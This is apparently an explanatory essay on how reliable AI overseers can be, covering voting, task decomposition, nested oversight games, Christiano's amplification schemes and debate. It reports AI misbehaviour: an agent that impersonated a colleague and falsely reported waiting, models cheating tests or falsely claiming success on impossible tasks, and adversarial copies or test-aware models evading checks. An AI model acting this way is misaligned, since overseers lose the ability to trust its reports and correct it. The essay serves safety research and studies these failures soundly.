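Designers of quantum computers already face this problem. *Limitations in quantum computing from resource constraints* (Fellous-Asiani, Chai and colleagues, 2020) notes that the usual proofs of fault tolerance assume a constant error rate per part, but in real machines the rate typically grows with size. In trapped-ion computers, for example, operations become less accurate as more ions share a trap.

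They study a scheme that stores each qubit, the quantum version of a bit, in seven qubits, then stores each of those in seven more, and so on. If each physical part fails with probability η, the error rate after k levels of this encoding is at most

(1/B) × (Bη) to the power 2ᵏ,

where 1/B is the threshold, about 1 in 10,000. As in Gács's hierarchy, each level roughly squares the error rate of the one below.

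Suppose each part's error rate, η, starts at 5 in a million. If η stays there, three levels of correction reduce the overall error rate to about 4 in a quadrillion. If η instead doubles with every level added, three levels reduce the overall rate only to about 7 in 100 million, and a fourth raises it to about 3 in a million. By then η is 80 in a million, which is still below the threshold, so adding correction can increase errors even when every part meets the usual standard.

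A limit on accuracy may not matter in practice, though. *The resource cost of large scale quantum computing* (2021) describes a machine with a fixed energy supply, where each part gets less energy and makes more errors as the machine grows. Its error rate can't approach zero, but its best achievable accuracy is still high enough for all practical purposes.

The comparison between quantum computers and overseers is also imperfect. Error correction requires a larger quantum computer, and making the computer larger makes its parts noisier. Adding overseers, however, doesn't make a task harder, and the overseers can divide the task among themselves.

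### Dividing the work into easy steps

The main reply to the argument that error rates rise with task difficulty is that a hard task may consist entirely of easy steps. If each overseer checks one small step, its error rate need not depend on how hard the whole task is.

The best demonstration is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, a system called MAKER queried fresh copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Each copy saw only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move.

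Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same. Waiting for a lead of k votes then selects the right answer with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, the system chooses a wrong move about once in a billion steps, so it has about a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake. Without voting, a model with the same error rate would have practically no chance. In the actual run, MAKER made no errors.

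The threshold in this formula is 1/2, well above the majority gate's 1/6, because ordinary software counts the votes and the formula assumes this software never fails. But the number of votes needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches 1/2. For a 90% chance of completing the puzzle, the system needs about 3 votes per move at an error rate of 0.1%, 10 at 10%, and 200 at 40%.

The error rate per move stayed remarkably stable as Meyerson and colleagues added disks, which is their most important result for the rising-error argument. The fault-tolerance theorems require exactly this stability. The rate stayed stable because the researchers supplied a strategy that works for any even number of disks. That strategy is a fixed specification, and so an anchor. The experiment shows that AI agents can carry out a very long plan reliably, but it doesn't test whether they can find a good plan or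 recognise a bad one. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from agents that divide up long multiplications themselves, but they leave open which tasks don't suit this approach.

Giving each move to a fresh agent also prevents earlier mistakes from making later ones more likely. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models that didn't reason before answering made more errors per step after earlier errors in the same run. But when Qwen3 reasoned before answering, its accuracy was still fairly stable after 100 turns.

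Most errors in the Hanoi experiment were scattered. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both, although each run probably contained only tens of errors. The error rate jumped from about 0.1% to about 10% when answers grew longer than roughly 700 tokens (words or parts of words). Errors were also less scattered when the researchers accepted overlong or badly formatted answers. The first two votes were then both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would explain. MAKER discarded such answers, yet one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

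If most answers are wrong on even one step, the whole run can fail, so the error rate on the hardest step matters more than the average.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory in which dividing a task and cross-checking the parts can bring errors close to zero. The theory assumes that a failed check leaves a gap instead of a wrong answer. It therefore doesn't cover debates between AI agents, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

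### Flaws that no single step reveals

Checking each step separately can miss a mistake in how the steps fit together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who saw only one of those turns would find nothing wrong.

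Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run, and its consequences became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool detected a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

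These figures make self-correction look worse than it is, because the study includes only failures. A team that noticed and repaired its mistake would probably have succeeded, so its run wouldn't appear in the sample. Claude, rather than a person, did the tracing, and it had high confidence in fewer than half of its records. Still, the study helps explain why the failures were hard to repair. Restoring the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough to repair only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

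Combining the results of the separate checks can be the hardest part. Bowkis and colleagues consider AI agents that gather evidence on whether a new model is safe. If the tests all rest on one false assumption, they can all miss the same flaw, like judges whose errors have a common cause.

Each test report could still be accurate and easy to check. But it is difficult to estimate how likely the tests are to fail together, and dividing the work among more overseers doesn't make this easier. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current proposals for scalable oversight have no good way to do it. This is the most serious objection to relying on decomposition, at least for judgements about safety. It matters less for software whose parts have precise specifications, where a computer can check how they fit together.

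### How AI judges do on difficult cases

Judges with similar average accuracy can differ much more on hard cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of models, instructions and settings for judging whether answers were correct. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst combination reached 92.7%. Changing the model altered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average, but by 12.7 points on ambiguous items. Someone who chose a judge by its overall score could therefore pick one that does poorly on ambiguous items. Making the models reason for longer didn't improve their accuracy.

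Cases also can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of summaries and found that how hard a case was for people correlated only weakly with how hard it was for AI. AI judges had relatively more trouble rating consistency, and people had relatively more trouble rating coherence. The study's predictions of which cases would be easy for people and hard for AI were modestly better than chance. Overseers could use such predictions to send those cases to a person, but this wouldn't help with cases that are hard for both.

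AI judges do worse when there is no clear standard of correctness. When METR recently had models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Designing and interpreting such tests is a large part of overseeing new models.

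If errors on hard tasks were scattered, more votes could remove them. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be consistent on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, because models trained on human verdicts would learn the same mistakes. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. It took experiments and a new theory to correct this belief, and polling more physicists would not have helped. The example shows that a whole field can share an error, but not how often AI judges do. There is more direct evidence that errors become less scattered as a model struggles, because errors bunched together in long, confused answers about the Towers of Hanoi, but this result comes from one small model on one puzzle.

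### False reports on impossible tasks

When a task is impossible, the right response is to report failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model was more honest. Both companies have since released newer models.

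False reports of success make hard tasks harder to oversee even if the overseer's error rate stays the same. The share of bad work among what the overseer approves grows as the model succeeds less often, as it does when developers train a model on approved answers. Suppose a model falsely claims success on 29% of the tasks it fails, and the overseer accepts every true claim and 10% of the false ones. About 0.3% of the accepted claims are false if the model solves 90% of its tasks, and about 21% are false if it solves only 10%.

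### The gap between overseer and overseen

A task that defeats one overseer may be easy for another, so difficulty also depends on how the overseer compares with the system it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from getting away with something:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
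- In Debate, a judge chooses between two opposing debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping.

The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, a player with a 400-point advantage should win ten games out of eleven. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by how people rated their answers on a public website.

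The games differed in which side gained more from general ability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, both roles improved, and Guards improved faster. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

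Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Adding steps narrows the capability gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but every step has to succeed.

In their model, suppose the final system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. Suppose also that a Guard has a 400-point rating advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. With one step, the two sides are evenly matched and oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the Guard wins each step 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, oversight succeeds 56% of the time. If Guards have no advantage at equal ability, oversight succeeds 9% of the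 time with one step and 6% with two. Nested oversight therefore helps only when checking is sufficiently easier than deceiving for models of equal ability.

For the four real games, with a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

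Debate is much less of an exception than it appears, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

These are projections from single games, because the researchers never ran a chain of overseers. They also extend the fitted lines beyond the models tested. In the Backdoor Code games that the models played, even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they deceived because the researchers instructed them to. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence about any real system. The general pattern that success depends on the gap and on which side gains more from general ability is more informative.

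### Whether overseers keep up

The difficulty at which AI models start to fail often is rising quickly. METR measures it with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives estimates of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

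METR published its newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. In METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

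Success half the time is far too unreliable for an overseer. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, a horizon of H hours means that it fails a task of length L with probability

1 − 2 to the power −L/H.

With a 40-hour horizon, the error rate stays below 1/6 for tasks of up to about ten and a half hours, and below 1% only for tasks of up to about 35 minutes. The constant-risk assumption fits at least one model reasonably well. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 55 minutes for 50% success and about 20 minutes for 80% success, compared with the 18 minutes the formula predicts for 80%.

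Estimates of long time horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) noted in January that it had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so progress from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons may also be much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

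All these figures describe how well models do tasks, and checking can be easier or harder than doing. But the same formula can illustrate a race between overseers and the work they check. Suppose checking a piece of work is like doing a task of length L, and an overseer now makes errors 2% of the time. If L and the overseer's horizon double at the same pace, the error rate stays at 2% indefinitely. If L doubles every 3.6 months, the time until the error rate reaches 1/6 depends on the overseer:

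| Overseer's horizon doubles every | Error rate reaches 1/6 after |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 9.5 years |
| 7.2 months | 1.9 years |
| never | 11 months |

An overseer can therefore improve quickly and still become less reliable at its job. There is some reason to expect overseers to fall behind on judgements that nobody can verify. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to training on tasks whose solutions a computer can check, and such training is harder where success is poorly defined. However, developers can use their newest model as the overseer and give it more time and better tools than the system it checks.

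People are the closest real example of an overseer that doesn't improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either did alone. They found that the people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more. On factual questions, people who kept talking to the model after the first exchange were less likely to answer correctly. Some of their success could have come from relying on their own answer when they knew it and trusting the model otherwise, but that strategy fails when the model is wrong about something they don't know.

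## Reliability amplification and its base overseer

An overseer that never improves will eventually fall behind the models it checks. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which builds the overseer from copies of the newest model, with a person in charge. This slow team answers questions that are too hard for one copy. A new model then learns to imitate the team, and copies of that model form the next team. Failures can become more common with every cycle, so in 2016 Christiano proposed a companion method, reliability amplification, to remove them.

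### How iterated amplification works

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explains the cycle with the example of a personal assistant. A first model learns to do the job as a person, H, would do it. The model is no better than H, but it is faster, and H can run many copies. In the amplification step, H asks one copy to schedule a client's meetings and another to balance the client's budget, then combines the results into better decisions than H could make alone. In the distillation step, a second model learns to produce the team's answers directly, which takes much less computation than running the team. H then leads a team of copies of the second model, and a third model learns to imitate that team.

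The first model doesn't have to be nearly as good as H. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tests a version in which the model begins by answering at random. H can answer some easy questions without help, and the model learns to answer those first. H can then use the model to answer slightly harder questions.

A commenter on the assistant example calculated that if H consults two copies each time, the nth model imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 people by the tenth model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the team also inspects the model as it learns. The team includes copies of that model, so the model helps to check itself.

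Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small puzzles. In one, the model was given a fixed way of shuffling up to 64 items and had to find where an item would be after many shuffles. The method splits the question of where an item is after 20 shuffles into two questions, first where it is after 10, then where an item in that position would be after 10 more. The models learnt all five puzzles almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers.

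The experiment shows that the cycle can be stable, but it had two perfect anchors. A short program took H's place and always divided the questions correctly. When it asked an elementary question, such as where one shuffle moves an item, it received the right answer immediately. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks.

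### How teams multiply failures

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of behaving badly, and one bad copy is enough to spoil the team's answer. A team of ten then fails 9.6% of the time. If the next model imitates the team faithfully, it also fails 9.6% of the time, and a team of ten such models fails 63% of the time. After a third cycle, the team almost always fails. This is equivalent to the chain without correction, but with the chain becoming ten times longer each cycle.

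The puzzle experiments showed a mild form of this. Each model was less accurate than the team it imitated. Teams were also slightly less accurate on questions that needed one more level of division, because those questions required several correct answers from the level below.

The problem is smaller if the new model learns from the team's ratings instead of copying its actions. If the team mistakenly approves a terrible action 1% of the time, the action's average rating is still very low, so a model trained to get high ratings will avoid it. This works only if the mistakes are random, because a terrible action that the team always approves gets a high average rating.

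### Three copies and a vote

Reliability amplification starts with an agent that is benign except with probability e. In Christiano's model, each copy is either entirely benign or actively adversarial, and the question doesn't affect which. The goal is to combine several copies into a team that is about as capable but much less likely to fail.

He proposes running three copies and letting them discuss the problem. Each copy suggests an action, then votes for every suggestion it approves of. The team takes the suggestion with the most approvals and breaks ties at random.

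Two or more of the copies are adversarial with probability 3e² − 2e³, the same expression as for von Neumann's gate, and Christiano assumes that the team fails in that case. Exactly one is adversarial with probability 3e(1 − e)². If q is the chance that a single adversarial copy gets a bad result past the two benign ones, then

P(team fails) = 3e² − 2e³ + 3qe(1 − e)².

For e = 1%, this gives:

| Chance q that one bad copy succeeds | Team's failure rate |
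|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 1/10 | 0.32% |
| 1/3 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3.0% |

In the best case, q is 0 and the failure rate falls from e to about 3e². Christiano expects a smaller improvement, since benign copies will sometimes miss a bad proposal. The failure rate is then roughly 3qe, so each round of voting divides it by a constant. If the benign copies can't tell good proposals from bad ones and the team chooses at random, q is 1/3 and the failure rate stays at about e.

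In a task with many decisions, the copies also need a shared plan that any of them could carry out. Suppose three benign copies, A, B and C, each have a different long-term plan, and the team takes the first step of A's. Only A knows how to continue, so if A fails later, B and C can't take over. The million-step Towers of Hanoi run avoided this problem because every agent received the same written strategy and the position of every disk.

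### When capability and reliability can both grow

Amplification makes the system more capable but less reliable. Voting among copies of the system makes it more reliable but less capable, because the copies spend time arguing instead of working on the task. Christiano derived a condition under which a mixture of amplification and voting improves both capability and reliability.

Suppose each capability step adds D′ to the system's capability and multiplies its error rate by R′. Each reliability step subtracts D from its capability and divides its error rate by R. After m capability steps and n reliability steps, capability has changed by mD′ − nD, and the error rate has changed by a factor of R′ᵐ/Rⁿ. Capability rises if

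m/n > D/D′,

and the error rate falls if

m/n < log R / log R′.

Some mixture satisfies both exactly when D/D′ is less than log R / log R′, which we can rearrange as

D′/log R′ > D/log R.

With base-10 logarithms, the left side is the capability gained for each tenfold rise in errors, and the right side is the capability lost for each tenfold fall.

For example, let D′ = 3, R′ = 10, D = 4 and R = 100. The left side is 3 and the right side is 2, so progress is possible. Three capability steps and two reliability steps raise capability by 9 − 8 = 1 and cut the error rate tenfold, since it is multiplied by 1,000/10,000. The proportions matter because one step of each kind also cuts errors tenfold but loses one unit of capability.

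The condition can fail by a small margin. If each reliability step divided errors by 20 instead of 100, the right side would be about 3.07 and no mixture would work. No mixture would work either if R stayed at 100 but a capability step multiplied errors by more than about 32. The condition assumes that the four numbers stay the same from step to step, but the error multiplier could rise above that level as tasks get harder.

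In the best case, voting reduces the error rate from e to 3e², so R is 1/(3e), which is about 33 at an error rate of 1% and about 333 at 0.1%. The condition therefore holds once the error rate is low enough, much as Gács's hierarchy works below its threshold. Christiano considered the general condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

### Whether copies can recognise a good answer

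Ordinary voting relies on correct copies giving the same answer, but many tasks have a range of good answers. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random from 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. If the copies can't recognise the bad answer, nothing they do will reduce the error rate below 1%.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a theorem that explains the difference. In a long chain of steps, taking the most common of several independent answers makes the whole chain reliable if, at every step, the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one by some fixed margin. The correct answer doesn't need a majority. But in Christiano's example, the bad answer and each good answer all have a 1% chance, so the margin is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

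Voting takes little compute when the margin exists. Meyerson and colleagues show that the lead an answer needs to win grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In their early test on long multiplications, some agents proposed ways to split a task in two and others voted on which split to use. This process resembles Christiano's alternation of capability and reliability steps.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove a general form of the 99-to-1 example. If any one of M possible answers might be the bad one and the model proposes all M equally often, even unlimited samples don't help identify it. A judge that compares a good answer with a bad one can add the missing information if it does even slightly better than chance. A majority vote over enough independent comparisons will then be reliable, as in Condorcet's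 theorem.

They tested this on 500 real programming tasks, using GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. AI judges rejected weak attempts, then compared the rest in pairs. Without seeing the tests that determined the score, the judges chose a correct attempt on 76.4% of the tasks, recovering almost four fifths of the possible gain over a single attempt.

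The result depended on what information the judges had. In a separate test with attempts by a Qwen model, giving the judges access to the rest of the program's code raised the success rate from 67.0% to 69.6% on the same attempts. In some other tests, the judges tended to favor the wrong attempts, and selection made the results worse.

This is good evidence that AI judges often do better than chance, which is the assumption Christiano most needs. But the bad attempts were ordinary programming mistakes. An adversarial copy would try to make a bad proposal look good, so the proposal would be harder to recognise as bad.

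### Whether copies can agree

The copies also have to settle on a shared plan, and small models often fail to reach even trivial agreements. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number, and none was malicious. Only 41.6% of the groups succeeded within 50 rounds. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen.

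Both models were small Qwen models. The larger had a success rate of 67.4%, compared with 15.8% for the smaller, so current frontier models might find the task easy. When the instructions warned that some agents might be malicious, the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though no agents were malicious.

When Berdoz and colleagues added malicious agents, groups usually ran out of time and rarely agreed on an invalid result. In Christiano's terms, running out of time is mostly a loss of capability, because a stalled team does no harm even though it does nothing useful.

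The benefit of discussion before the vote is less clear. In the model of *Debate or Vote* (2025), each agent's probability of being right stays the same on average however long the agents talk, because they are as likely to talk one another out of the truth as into it. Most of the improvement comes from the final majority vote, and experiments with language models fit this fairly well. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that discussion can improve answers on average, even before the vote, if training teaches agents to criticise what they hear in a way that favours the truth.

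### Whether copies are equally able

Christiano's scheme also assumes that the copies have roughly equal abilities. A malicious superintelligence in a team with two well-meaning people would probably get its way despite having only one vote.

An adversarial copy could succeed without winning approval for its own proposal. If the two benign copies make different proposals, it can cast the deciding vote for the one with a flaw that only it has noticed. In the worst case, a single adversarial copy always succeeds, so q is 1. The vote then raises the failure rate from 1% to about 3%, because a team of three is about three times as likely as a single copy to include an adversarial one.

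### What the human start determines

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists three properties that the method needs. Amplification must preserve the system's alignment with H's values, distillation must preserve it too, and at least some people must be able to keep improving their work by delegating to assistants. The first two properties preserve alignment, but none of the three creates it. If H has bad aims or poor judgement, a process that preserves alignment with H will preserve those flaws too.

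H is therefore the anchor, and H's role continues after the first model. Iterated amplification has no external test of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how H divides questions and combines the results, which often involves value judgements. For example, someone comparing two designs for a city's transit system has to decide how to weigh present costs against distant ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict H's decisions so that H doesn't have to take part every time, but that model also learns its standard from H.

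Christiano notes that the reliability of the human and of the learning process each limit how low the error rate can go. Suppose a round of three capability steps and two reliability steps divides the error rate by ten, but imperfect imitation then adds 0.1 percentage points. Over many rounds, the error rate settles at about 0.11%, because each round adds new imitation errors after its reliability steps.

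A vote among several teams can remove H's occasional lapses, but not H's systematic errors, because H leads every team.

### Inputs that defeat every copy

Reliability amplification can't help with questions that most copies get wrong, and repeated checking has the same limit. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that taking the majority verdict from independent runs of a checker makes the result more reliable without changing which proposals the checker tends to accept.

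Christiano proposed security amplification for these cases. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines a team made of copies of himself. If each copy has an urge to do harm on one random day in a million, voting might reduce the team's rate to one day in a billion. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the team, it would persuade all ten of any ten copies who were shown it. He calls such an input an attack, and security amplification is meant to make attacks harder to find.

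The basic idea is to divide each input so finely that no copy of the agent sees enough of it to be at risk. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy could know only that there is a sentence made of certain words, while other copies hold the words and answer questions about them. Together, the copies might then work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase.

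To make this precise, Christiano defines the complexity of a query Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a person asked to invent a query at random would produce Q. With base-2 logarithms, an attack that turns up once in 100 million random queries has a complexity of about 27 bits. The plan works if the team can divide every query above some basic level into simpler ones, and if every query at or below that level is safe. An attack on the team then has to be more complex than the simplest attack on one person, and repeating the process raises the bar further.

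Christiano thinks people could partly test whether simple queries are safe. Ten people each trying a new query every 30 seconds would get through about two million in a year, and deliberately searching for attacks would make each query a stronger test. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries contain no attack on a careful overseer, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

Dividing the input this finely also removes some abilities. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly, and after enough division the team may do no better than looking up words in a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss and called the result an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion or so most common queries. The proposal depends on whether enough copies of such an overseer could still reason through any problem, which he left open. He later added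 that this way of dividing inputs can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

A team can also be unsafe even if each member is safe. Suppose one copy answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which action would best achieve it. Both questions look harmless, but together the copies form a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's wishes and might resist a user who tries to correct that estimate. To avoid this, the person overseeing the copies has to know which combinations of harmless questions are dangerous, and Christiano expects this to require theoretical progress as well as good sense.

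## What interactive proofs and debate require of the verifier

Reliability amplification needs most of the copies to be well-meaning. Computer scientists have also studied a harder case, in which a weak verifier questions a much stronger party that may lie in any way. Some of their results are strong, but all require the verifier to do its own part correctly.

### How a weak verifier catches a powerful liar

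In an interactive proof, the prover who argues for a statement may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has little time and makes some of its choices at random. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the standard definition, which has two conditions:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can always get the verifier to accept it.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts it with probability at most δ, for some small δ, whatever the prover does.

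For example, suppose a prover claims that two networks, each with a thousand points, have different structures, meaning that no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. There are far too many renumberings for the verifier to try them all. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, renumbers its points at random, and asks the prover which network the result came from.

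If the networks differ in structure, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the shuffled copy came from. If they have the same structure, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even an all-powerful prover is right only half the time. A prover that falsely claims the networks differ therefore has less than one chance in a million of answering correctly in all of 20 rounds.

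Soundness holds against every possible prover, but only if the verifier follows the rules and keeps its coin flips secret. A lying prover who can predict the flips can answer correctly in all 20 rounds, so passing them doesn't show that its claim is true.

Random errors by the verifier do less damage. Suppose it marks 10% of answers wrongly. A lying prover still passes each round half the time, but an honest prover now passes all 20 rounds only 12% of the time. The verifier can fix this by accepting the claim if it marks at least 15 of the 20 answers correct. An honest prover then succeeds 99% of the time, and a lying prover 2% of the time.

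Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a similar trade-off for a person who questions a language model and rejects its claim at the first failed check. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Their guarantees require known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out a check, and somebody has to establish those limits for each kind of task.

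Some lies are also hard to catch by sampling. In one example, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule against fixed records. If one of 500 requirements is violated, a single check has a 0.2% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the organiser has to check 475 of them, which saves little work.

### Checking a program against itself

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied the same idea to software bugs. Their program checker tests a program's answer by running the same program on related questions. The checker almost always accepts the answer if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reports a bug if the answer is wrong. When a program reports that two networks differ, for example, the checker can pick one at random, shuffle it, and use the program to test whether the result matches the first network. If the two networks are actually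 the same, the shuffled copy doesn't show which one was picked, so the program has no way to determine which reply the checker expects.

A year later, Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get correct answers from some faulty programs. Suppose a program should multiply a whole number x from 0 to 100 by 7 and give the remainder after division by 101. It is wrong on five of the 101 inputs, including x = 20, for which it gives 0 instead of 39 every time it runs.

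But the correct function f has the property that, for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r),

with all the arithmetic done modulo 101. The user can therefore choose r at random and ask about x + r and r instead of x. With r = 50, the program gives 86 for the input 70 and 47 for the input 50, and 86 − 47 is 39.

Each of these two inputs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the program has less than a 10% chance of getting at least one wrong. The majority answer from 11 tries, each with a new r, is wrong at most 0.03% of the time.

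The random shift turns a systematic error into a random one, which voting alone can't do. A method that did this for AI overseers would be very useful.

The method works only because the user knows the algebra in advance. The user can test whether the program's answers for random x and y add up to its answer for x + y. This shows whether the program nearly always multiplies by some fixed number, but a program that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would also pass. The user therefore also needs a correct value from elsewhere, such as f(1) = 7. The anchor consists of the small checker, the algebraic rule and the known value, all of which have to be right.

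Nobody knows a rule like this for questions such as "Is this research plan safe?" The method also assumes that the program's answers don't depend on earlier questions, but an AI model that recognised the test could answer all the questions as if the number were 8.

### Debate and the human oracle

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using two provers for questions without known algebraic structure. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In an early experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

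The theory explains how a judge can settle a question without following the whole argument. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims to know the result of a million-step computation, and the other, Bob, disagrees. Alice states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If her result is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain a mistake, and Bob chooses a half that does. Repeating this on the chosen half, 20 times in all, leaves a single step for the judge to check.

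With optimal play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if doing so takes a very long time. A judge who reads one argument with no opponent can settle only questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof.

In practice, the last step often depends on human judgement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical dispute about a large code change that narrows to one function, then to a call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library the company runs, which a person can quickly check. The theory models this person as a human oracle, a function that a protocol can query but not inspect.

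The oracle rules out using the most famous theorem about interactive proofs, which is that a single prover can convince a weak verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. The proof translates every step of the computation into algebra, and nobody can do that for a step such as "ask a person whether this study is flawed". Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem is false for computations that use an oracle. Researchers in the field therefore want results that "relativise", meaning that they still hold when everyone has access to an oracle.

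Suppose a computation asks people 1,000 yes/no questions, and its result is whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer reverses the result, so a verifier facing a single dishonest prover has to check almost all the answers. In a debate, an honest opponent can point to the false answer, and the verifier checks only that one.

The verifier therefore relies mainly on the opposing debater to find errors. The theorem shows that an honest, capable debater can win, but not that either debater will be honest. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful, and that this assumption may be unrealistic. The usual reply is that each debater gains by exposing the other's lies.

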